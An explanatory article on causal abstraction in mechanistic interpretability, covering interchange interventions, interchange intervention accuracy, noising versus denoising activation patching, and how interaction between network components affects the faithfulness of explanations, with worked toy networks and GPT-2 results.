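# Faithfulness of causal abstractions of neural networks whose components interact

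## What is a causal abstraction of a neural network, and how is one tested?

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a small causal model that explains how the network arrives at its outputs. Each variable in the model stands for some part of the network. The abstraction is faithful if changing a variable has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. Research on causal abstraction is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow.

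Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can already give a causal explanation of everything a neural network does in terms of weights, vectors and activation functions. People cannot take in an explanation of that size, so an abstraction leaves out detail to make it readable. The result may be plausible but have no connection to what happens inside the network. This risk is greater when parts of the network interact, meaning that the effect of one part depends on the state of others, because a model with three or four variables can easily leave out such a dependence.

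### The network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that compute each variable from others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a chosen value and compute everything downstream by the usual rules. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, internal activations and outputs, and its weights determine the rules. The network is the low-level model, and the small causal model proposed to explain it is the high-level model. Scientists have also applied causal abstraction to the weather and economies, but in a neural network the experimenter can read and set every variable exactly.

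Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers each compute something from the stream and add the result back to it. An attention head moves information between positions by adding a weighted mixture of information from the positions available to it. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing its vector through a row of neurons with a nonlinear response. Here, "component" means anything in the network that one can intervene on, whether a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations.

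The network finally converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is a more probable continuation. Researchers often reduce the output to a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. For example, a good model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so the natural measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Completing sentences of this form is called the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and it is a standard test case.

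### Alignment and constructive abstraction

Comparing a network with a proposed explanation requires an alignment, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable in the explanation. The alignment divides the network's low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each of the explanation's high-level variables and one, possibly empty, for those that correspond to nothing in the explanation. For each high-level variable, it also includes a map from the values of the corresponding group to the values of that variable.

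Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task about pairs of shapes. The input is four shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables: $Y_1$ records whether the first two shapes are the same, and $Y_2$ records whether the last two are. The output $Z$ records whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Their alignment matches $Y_1$ with four neurons of the first hidden layer and $Y_2$ with the other four. It matches $Z$ with the two output neurons, and the map for $Z$ returns True whenever the "True" neuron has the larger value. The neurons of the later hidden layers go into the discarded group. Discarded components stay in the network and keep computing during every test from whatever values reach them.

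To map a hidden group of neurons to its high-level variable, we run each input through both models and stipulate that the group's activations stand for the value the variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but different values of the variable, the alignment fails at once. The map covers only activations that some input produces, so setting the group to any other values has no counterpart in the high-level model.

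With an alignment in hand, faithfulness becomes a requirement that two procedures agree. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into high-level terms. Or one can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the high-level model. In symbols, for every intervention $i$ on the network that has a high-level counterpart,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

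Here $L_i$ is the low-level model under the intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all variables then take. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the network into a state of the high-level model $H$, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. When the equation holds without exception under an alignment, $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$. The shapes network has 81 possible inputs, and a program reportedly confirmed the equation for every intervention with a counterpart. The network was built to satisfy the equation, so this result shows only that the definition can be met.

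The definition is older than its use on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues trace it to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), who defined exact transformations between causal models, and to Beckers and Halpern (2019), who added the idea that each high-level variable should correspond to its own cluster of low-level ones. Neither set of definitions requires the low-level system to be a network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to networks through a three-stage procedure: writing down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, searching for an alignment, and checking it by experiment. The 2025 paper then generalised the theory and described many existing interpretability methods as special cases of it.

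### One interchange intervention, step by step

The experiment in the third stage is the interchange intervention. The model runs on a base input, and a second input, called the source, supplies a replacement value. The Stanford AI Lab explains it in a blog post with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a sum $S_1$, holds the third in a separate place $w$, and then adds $S_1$ and $w$.

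In the causal model, the base input (1, 3, 5) gives an $S_1$ of 4 and an output of 9. The source input (4, 5, 6) gives an $S_1$ of 9 and an output of 15. If we run the model on the base input again but fix $S_1$ at 9, its value on the source input, the output becomes 14 because the third number is still 5. This prediction is about a state that combines values from both inputs, and it follows only if the computation passes through $S_1$.

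We then do the same to the network. Suppose the hypothesis places $S_1$ in a hidden state $L_3$. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store the activation at $L_3$. Next, we run it on (1, 3, 5), replace the activation at $L_3$ with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual. An output of 14 is one piece of evidence that $L_3$ plays the role of $S_1$. An output of 9 would suggest that $L_3$ has no influence here, and 15 that it also carries the third number. To establish the match, we have to repeat the comparison for all pairs of inputs, or in practice for a large sample.

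The method also allows joint interchange interventions, in which the experimenter fixes several variables at once, each to the value it takes on its own source input. For the adder, one could take $S_1$ from (4, 5, 6) and $w$ from (2, 2, 8) while running on (1, 3, 5). The causal model returns 9 + 8 = 17, and the network should too if the experimenter overwrites both matching locations. Joint interventions are far more numerous than single-variable ones. In the shapes example, fixing one intermediate variable takes a base and a source, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations, while fixing both from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. The definition of constructive abstraction covers these joint cases, but the tests that introduced the method to neural networks examined only one intermediate variable at a time.

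An experimenter can also test components other than individual neurons by re-expressing the activations in other coordinates, for instance with a learned rotation, and then swapping values along the new axes.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network will rarely match a hand-written model in every case, so researchers report the share of cases in which it does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a single high-level variable $V$ as

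$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, each drawn from $N$ possible inputs. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output after the interchange intervention, and $\Pi(V)$ is the group of components aligned with $V$. The function $\kappa$ turns the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the highest logit. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means the high-level model, reduced to its inputs, its output and $V$, is a constructive abstraction of the network.

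The same paper uses a very small network to show how much IIA and ordinary accuracy can differ. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 1 for True and 0 for False. It has two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second input, and the second neuron computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second input. The output neuron adds the two values and subtracts 1, and a positive result means True.

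| Input | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Sum minus 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | False |

All four answers are correct. The causal model being tested has variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, which hold the first and second inputs, and an output that is True when both are True. The alignment pairs $V_1$ with the first hidden neuron and $V_2$ with the second.

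With (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, intervening on $V_1$ makes it True in the causal model. $V_2$ is already True, so the model outputs True. In the network, the first hidden neuron receives the value 0.45 and the second keeps its 0.50. Their sum minus 1 is −0.05, so the network outputs False. The four inputs give 16 ordered pairs for each variable, or 32 interventions, and Geiger and colleagues report that six fail. The network therefore has an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%, despite its perfect accuracy.

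This happens because the weights give each hidden neuron a small contribution, 0.05, from the input it supposedly ignores. On (True, True), both contributions are present and the sum is 1.05. The sum falls to 1.00 if one is missing and to 0.95 if both are. The network therefore needs both contributions to get the right answer on this input, but the causal model includes neither. Ordinary runs don't reveal this because both contributions are always present when both inputs are True.

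The IIA of 81.25% may understate or overstate how well the network matches the causal model. Four of the six failures are exact ties, in which the sum minus 1 is zero. If a tie counted as True, only two interventions would fail and the IIA would be 93.75%. But the causal model answers True in only eight of the 32 cases, so a network that always answered False would score 75%. The real network matches the causal model in two of those eight cases, and in both the base and source are the same input, (True, True), so the intervention changes nothing. It fails the other six, in which the base and source differ.

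The example's point about output accuracy also applies to other networks. If base and source are always the same input, an interchange intervention leaves the network unchanged, so IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note. In the AND network, the four inputs produce only four of the sixteen combinations of hidden values that are possible when each neuron's value can come from a different run. Perfect accuracy therefore gives no information about the network's output on the other twelve. Correct outputs can count against an explanation that predicts different ones, but they give little reason to prefer an explanation to a rival that predicts the same outputs through a different mechanism. The example does not show how often trained networks are like this. Its weights were chosen to make the point, and a single training update aimed at the intervened outputs raised IIA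 to 100%.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

A single failed intervention is enough to make a claim of constructive abstraction false, and by that standard nearly every explanation of a trained network is false. The 2021 study already had to use a weaker standard. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that is small by present standards, on the logically difficult task of deciding whether one sentence with several quantifiers follows from another. BERT reached about 88% accuracy, against 46% for a simpler LSTM network. They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest subset of examples within which every pair agreed with a causal model of the logic. For almost every variable they tested, they found a sizeable subset for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM network.

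This claim is exact for part of the input space and carries no guarantee outside it. The safeguard against trivial agreement was also weak, since a subset qualified if the answer should change for just one pair in it. Still, interchange interventions found only a few locations where information about the relation between two noun phrases affected the answer. Probes, a more common method that trains classifiers to read a quantity off a network's activations, detected that relation at nearly every location examined.

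The 2025 theory replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It defines approximate abstraction using a measure of how similar the network's translated state is to the high-level model's state, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that condenses the results into one number. One may then set a cutoff and accept the high-level model if its score passes. IIA is the special case in which similarity means "same output" and the statistic is the average. Other choices are equally legitimate. In an earlier treatment of approximate abstraction, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern took the largest discrepancy over all interventions. By that measure the AND network fails completely, since one wrong answer is as bad as six. An average is suitable for judging how well the explanation usually predicts, while a maximum is better when relying on it in a case where an error would have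 serious consequences. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the distribution over interventions.

### Activation patching in two directions

Much experimental work on language models uses the same operation, called activation patching, without a high-level model for comparison. Researchers replace an activation with one from another run and measure how much the output changes, usually in logit difference. To test an abstraction, they instead check whether the output equals the one that the high-level model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, the preprint of the 2025 paper, proposed treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but noted that some authors use "patching" more loosely, for instance for replacing an activation with zeros.

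Patching experiments start from a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. For the IOI task the corrupted sentence might end with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right continuation. There are then two ways to patch a component:

- Noising puts the corrupted activation into a clean run. The clean input is the base and the corrupted input the source. The effect is the amount by which the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls.
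- Denoising puts the clean activation into a corrupted run, with the roles of base and source exchanged. The effect is the amount by which the same logit difference recovers.

A large noising effect means that the behaviour suffers when this component alone carries the wrong information. A large denoising effect means that restoring this component alone brings back some of the behaviour, even though everything upstream and alongside it remains corrupted. The AND network shows that whether the two effects agree can depend on where they are measured. Suppose the clean input is (True, True), the corrupted input is (False, False), and we patch the first hidden neuron. Noising lowers the sum before the threshold by 0.50, and denoising raises it by the same amount. However, noising changes the final answer from True to False, while denoising leaves it at False because the sum of 0.50 is still well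 short of 1. The effects on the final answer differ because, after the threshold, the neuron's effect depends on the value of the other neuron.

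## Does interaction between components make a causal abstraction false?

Interaction does not by itself make a causal abstraction false. Two components interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Faithfulness only requires that corresponding interventions on the network and the high-level model have corresponding results, whether or not the effects are additive. For example, if the network combines two quantities by AND, the high-level model can do the same.

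Interaction can make a causal abstraction false when the high-level model or the alignment leaves it out. The alignment may cover only some of the components that carry a variable, a discarded component may change what a retained one does, or two variables may each pass every test alone but fail when both change at once.

### Exact abstractions that contain interaction

Geiger and colleagues give a case in which the rule is AND and the abstraction is exact. Their network takes two binary inputs and stores them in two hidden neurons along axes turned by 20°:

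$$y_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ + x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

Each neuron therefore holds a mixture of both inputs. The output neuron undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered values and returns 1 only if they sum to 2. If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20°, the new coordinates hold $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. Geiger and colleagues prove that such a one-to-one re-expression preserves the results of all matching interventions. If we match $V_1$ and $V_2$ with the new coordinates, the model "$V_1$ AND $V_2$" is exact. Starting from (0, 0), the whole effect is still interaction, because raising either coordinate alone to 1 leaves the output at 0 and raising both changes it to 1.

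The same AND model fails on the same network if we change only the alignment, skipping the rotation and matching $V_1$ with the first neuron and $V_2$ with the second. If we put the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the model predicts 1, but the network's weighted sum is about 2.20 instead of 2, so the network returns 0. Six of the 32 single-variable interventions fail, as many as in the earlier AND network and for the same reason.

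A causal abstraction can also be false when the network's components don't interact. Before applying its threshold, the earlier AND network just adds the values of its two hidden neurons. The model $0.5V_1 + 0.55V_2$ gives the correct sum on all four inputs. But if we run the network on (False, True) and replace the first neuron's value with its value from (True, False), the sum is 0.95, while the corresponding replacement in the model gives 1.05.

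Whether components interact also depends on the scale of the output. Two positive numbers interact when the output is their product, but not when it is the logarithm of that product, which is the sum of their logarithms. This change of scale does not affect exact agreement, because if we take the logarithm of both the network's output and the causal model's, they agree on exactly the same interventions as before.

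Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, work through an older example from outside neural networks. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition, and two advertisements may influence each of them. The low-level model has a variable for every vote. The high-level model replaces these with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and the petition succeeds if the total exceeds 49. The groups interact, because 33 yes votes from one group cannot carry the petition alone, but 66 from two groups can. The high-level model is still a constructive abstraction, because the result depends on the individual votes only through the group totals.

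### A variable matched to only some of its carriers

In a constructed example, a network has one binary input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both copy it. The output is $h_1$ OR $h_2$. The proposed high-level model has a single intermediate variable $V$, with $V = x$ and output $= V$, and it gives the correct output on every run without an intervention. We match $V$ with $h_1$ alone and leave $h_2$ in the discarded group. The table shows what happens when we replace the value of $h_1$ in this network and in a second one that uses AND instead of OR.

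| Base $x$ | Source $x$ | Model predicts | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The OR network fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because $h_2$ still holds a 1. The AND network fails when the base is 0 and the source is 1, because $h_2$ still holds a 0. IIA is 75% for both, but a neuron with no effect would score 50%, since the two pairs with identical base and source pass automatically. If we match $V$ with both neurons and replace them together, IIA is 100% for either network.

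The two interactions have opposite signs, but both networks get the same IIA score. In the OR network, either neuron alone can raise the output from 0 to 1, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the AND network, neither neuron can do this alone, so their joint effect is larger than that sum.

The tests fail here because the alignment is incomplete, and interaction only determines which of them fail. If the output were the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$, with no interaction, replacing $h_1$ alone would give one half whenever base and source differ. That matches neither possible prediction, so IIA would fall to 50%.

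*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a nearly identical network to illustrate a problem with circuits. A circuit is a subset of components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The usual check is to replace everything outside the subset and measure how much of the behaviour survives. This measures circuit faithfulness, which is different from the faithfulness of an abstraction. If we replace outside neurons with 0, the circuit containing only $h_1$, the circuit containing only $h_2$, and the circuit containing both all reproduce the OR network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, and no rule that treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ alike can choose between them, because the two neurons are interchangeable.

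Interventions on single neurons show which circuit is faithful. If we set $h_1$ to 0 on an input of 1, the full network still outputs 1 because of $h_2$, but the circuit with only $h_1$ outputs 0. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the full network under every such intervention.

### Discarded components that change an effect

Dropping a component from the explanation amounts to claiming that one can ignore it. Geiger and colleagues call this operation marginalization and connect it with the question, from the philosophy of science, of how reliably a cause produces its effect when background conditions vary. They write that their definition essentially guarantees perfect reliability.

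The demand is so strict because the high-level model has one rule for each variable, and the rule's only inputs are variables the model retains. If those inputs have the same values in two runs, the rule returns the same result in both. But a discarded component can differ between the runs. If it changes the effect of a retained component, the network may produce two different results, at least one of which doesn't match the model's.

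In the voting example, suppose the first advertisement persuades people only when the second has also run. If we drop the second advertisement from the model, along with whatever decides whether it runs, running the first raises the number of yes votes on some occasions and not on others. No rule that computes the votes from the first advertisement alone can be correct in both cases.

Discarding a component is harmless if the high-level model can still compute its contribution from what remains. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden neuron holds $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for $x_2 - x_1$, and a third holds $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half the sum of the three. The high-level model can omit the third neuron if its rule for the output computes $x_1 + x_2$ directly from the inputs.

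The same requirement applies to discarded detail within a variable. Geiger and colleagues merge the first two neurons into a binary variable that records whether $x_1$ is the larger number, and the output rule uses this variable to pick $x_1$ or $x_2$. They present the result as a constructive abstraction. It is correct on ordinary runs, but the two models disagree under an interchange intervention. On the input (5, 3), the first two neurons hold 2 and 0. If we put those values into a run on (1, 4), the network returns half of 2 + 0 + 5, which is 3.5. The matching intervention on the high-level model sets the binary variable to mark $x_1$ as the larger number, so the model returns 1. The outputs differ because the binary variable leaves out the size of the difference between the inputs, which still affects the network's output.

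A trained network is unlikely to meet such a strict condition for all text, so researchers usually test an explanation on a narrow family of inputs, such as IOI sentences. Some discarded components may hardly vary on those inputs, and an explanation that passes the test can still fail on inputs where they vary more.

### Separate tests that pass and joint tests that fail

A second constructed example has binary inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which the hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ copy. The inputs also reach the output by the bypass, meaning the routes that go around the hidden neurons. The output is

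$$y = h_1 + h_2 + c\,(h_1 - x_1)(h_2 - x_2), \qquad c \neq 0$$

The high-level model has $V_1 = x_1$, $V_2 = x_2$ and output $V_1 + V_2$, and the alignment matches $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. Without an intervention, each neuron equals its input, both brackets are zero, and the network returns $x_1 + x_2$. If we replace $h_1$ alone, the second bracket is still zero, so the output is the new value of $h_1$ plus $x_2$, as the high-level model predicts. The same holds for $h_2$, so the abstraction passes every test that intervenes on only one variable, however large $c$ is.

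Now we replace the values of both neurons, each from its own source. With $c = 1$, a base of (0, 0) and sources that each supply a 1, the model predicts 2 and the network returns 3. The extra term is nonzero exactly when both replacement values differ from the base values. If base and sources are independent and uniform, each value differs half the time, so a quarter of the joint tests fail.

The perfect single-variable scores show that the high-level model is exact if we keep only $V_1$ between inputs and output, and also if we keep only $V_2$. But the model that contains both variables is false.

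This is why the definitions require joint interventions. For a constructive abstraction, Lorenz and Tull require agreement under interventions on every subset of the non-input variables. Their version for interchange interventions covers every choice of disjoint subsets, each with its own source. Ten intermediate variables have 1,023 non-empty subsets. The same problem arises in activation patching, where Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that scores for single components need not predict the effect of patching them together.

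The failures in the joint tests involve artificial states, because no input makes $h_1$ differ from $x_1$. But a single-variable test also creates such a state whenever it sets $h_1$ to a value that differs from the $x_1$ on the bypass. Anyone who accepts single-variable tests as evidence therefore needs a further reason to dismiss the joint ones. Whether trained networks contain terms like this one, and which joint tests would expose them, are empirical questions.

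### Overdetermination, preemption and grouping

The OR network is a small example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each is sufficient alone. Most interpretability experiments use a counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test systematically misses redundant causes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the rocks shatter it. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each push a third close to its maximum activation. Removing either one changes little, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

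In preemption, one cause prevents the other from acting. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Mueller's example from language models is the backup heads of GPT-2 small (2019), which are attention heads that take over when an experimenter removes others. According to Mueller, simple removal reveals the first cause but not the backup, which has an effect only once the first cause is gone. This holds if the backup compensates only partially. If it restored the output completely, removing the first cause would not reveal that cause either.

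It is unclear how common either pattern is. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He added that when several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each can be detected. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, now think both patterns are probably frequent, but they infer this from how common redundancy is in neural networks rather than from a count. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, only some of the backup heads gained influence when the heads they were thought to replace were removed.

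Mueller argues that the components missed by one-at-a-time tests may not be random, which matters to researchers who would accept a few omissions to keep the search manageable. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these tests will miss those kinds more often. He also considers the objection that effects in networks are a matter of degree. In practice, researchers tend to choose a cutoff and drop every component whose effect falls below it, which brings the yes-or-no problem back.

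For the abstraction of the OR network, overdetermination leads to a wrong rejection rather than a wrong acceptance. Matching $V$ to $h_1$ alone leaves out the other carrier, so some tests fail, and the experimenter may blame the high-level model, which is correct, instead of the alignment. The result also depends on the direction of the test. Replacing $h_1$ with 0 in a run on $x = 1$ changes nothing, but replacing it with 1 in a run on $x = 0$ switches the output on. Mueller recommends trying both directions and keeping a component if either has an effect. IIA over all pairs includes both directions.

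Testing in both directions detects $h_1$, but the alignment is incomplete until we group $h_1$ with $h_2$. Grouping can also deal with preemption. If the group includes the first cause and all its backups, the experimenter fixes them all, so no backup can respond to the change.

The grouped alignment passes partly because it is tested on fewer states. Both neurons take their values from the same source, so the network never enters a state in which one holds 0 and the other 1. We could cover those mixed states by giving them high-level values too. For the OR network, $V$ would be 1 if either neuron is 1, and for the AND network, $V$ would be 1 only if both are. The model "output $= V$" would then hold for every combination, because the alignment would include the interaction. The definition allows this, and the voting example similarly reduces 33 votes to a total. However, the OR and AND networks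 would then have the same high-level model, even though damaging one neuron affects them differently. Predicting the effect of removing or editing a single component therefore requires a more detailed model.

It is also hard to know which components to group. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, but a search that adds one component at a time can miss a pair whose members have no effect separately. A grouping may also be valid only on narrow data. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which affect a third that predicts country names. On some texts the first two have nearly the same effect and look like copies of a single variable, but on more varied texts their effects would differ.

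Grouping also cannot remove an interaction with something outside the group. In the constructed network with the extra term, we could treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one group that holds the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ and take both values from one source. The bypass would still carry the base inputs, so a quarter of the tests would fail under uniform inputs. The high-level rule has to change instead. If we keep $V_1$ and $V_2$ separate and make the output $V_1 + V_2 + c\,(V_1 - x_1)(V_2 - x_2)$, the model matches the network in every single and joint test.

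## How strongly do components of trained language models interact?

Interaction between components can be larger than the effect an experimenter is trying to measure, but its size depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter compares. The fullest account is *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched attention heads individually and in groups, mostly in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They repeated some measurements in other small and medium open models.

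### Interaction from four runs

Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input and $M$ a component. $Y(a, M(a'))$ stands for the output when the model runs on $a$ with $M$ fixed at the value it takes on $a'$. Four runs are enough: the ordinary runs $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$, and the patched runs $Y(a, M(a'))$ and $Y(a', M(a))$. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE):

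$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

In both cases the same component moves between the same two values. Only the bypass differs, since it carries the corrupted input in the first case and the clean input in the second. The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two effects:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

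A positive INT means the component contributes more when the bypass is clean, and a negative INT means it contributes less. In the table below, the component $M$ and its bypass $B$ each have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

| Output | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a')$ | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
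| $M$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| $M + B$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A study that reports only the effects of noising will rate components that combine as an OR as irrelevant, and a study that reports only the effects of denoising will do the same for components that combine as an AND.

The bypass also has its own effect, the pure direct effect, $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$. The total effect, $Y(a) - Y(a')$, is the sum of the pure direct effect, PIE and INT. For AND, the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, so the whole effect is interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither has an effect without the other, but the treatment works.

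The names are confusing. Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" keeps the bypass at its baseline value, so it is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. They follow a later convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by using the terms "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". Epidemiologists call INT mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it with the same four terms.

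### The bypass and the curvature of later layers

The attention heads and MLP layers of a transformer add to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there, so information can bypass any one of them. If we patch one head, the earlier contents of the stream and the outputs of the other heads in its layer still come from the original input.

The later layers receive one vector $z$, the sum of the component's output and the bypass. The addition itself creates no interaction, so INT depends on how the later layers process $z$. If they were affine (a linear map plus a constant), the component would contribute the same amount whatever the bypass carried. Real layers are not affine, because attention weights depend on products of vectors, MLP neurons respond nonlinearly, and a normalisation step divides each vector by a measure of its size.

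Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi(z)$ the model's output as a function of $z$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

The values of $z$ in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram $P$. The Hessian $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the output curves, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over $P$. Second derivatives appear because NIE and PIE are each a change in the output as the component moves, and INT is how much that change differs as the bypass moves.

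The simplest case is a product. Suppose the output is $m \cdot b$, the component moves $m$ from 0 to 2, and the bypass moves $b$ from 0 to 3. The output is 6 on the clean input and 0 in the other three runs, so INT is 6. The formula also gives 6, because the displacements are 2 and 3 and the mixed second derivative is 1.

INT is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if, over $P$, the output is the sum of one term that depends only on the change in the component and another that depends only on the change in the bypass, as happens when the later layers are affine.

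The bound is only an upper limit on INT. INT is small when the two inputs are similar and the curvature is moderate, but it can also be small when the inputs are very different, because the displacements may lie in directions in which the output hardly curves. For six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted value, and found that the average size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

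### How far noising and denoising disagree

Researchers often use patching scores to rank components and keep the highest-scoring ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore ranked every attention head by mean NIE and by mean PIE, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
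|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The order of the GPT-2 small results fits the bound. In subject-verb agreement, the clean and corrupted sentences differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so the component and the bypass change little. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to give a plausible end year after text such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative because they share a model and a task. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones, instead of swapping them, lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. A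 figure for a head's interaction therefore means little without the pair of inputs used to measure it.

The low correlations in GPT-2 medium and XL do not prove that interaction grows with size, because they are the lowest values from a set of open models that also includes Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Spearman correlation also gives every head equal weight, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how heads with little effect are ranked. In GPT-2 small, at least, the disagreement also involves heads that are near the top of one ranking and far down the other.

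The bound also explains why Vig and colleagues (2020), who introduced this kind of mediation analysis to language models, found NIE and PIE nearly equal on a dataset in which the corrupted sentence changes one pronoun. They adopted a no-interaction assumption.

Components interact less in compiled transformers than in trained ones. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct explanation in advance and can use the resulting transformers to grade methods that search for circuits. Among the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository, 99 had an INT below 0.00001 in absolute value for every component and input pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

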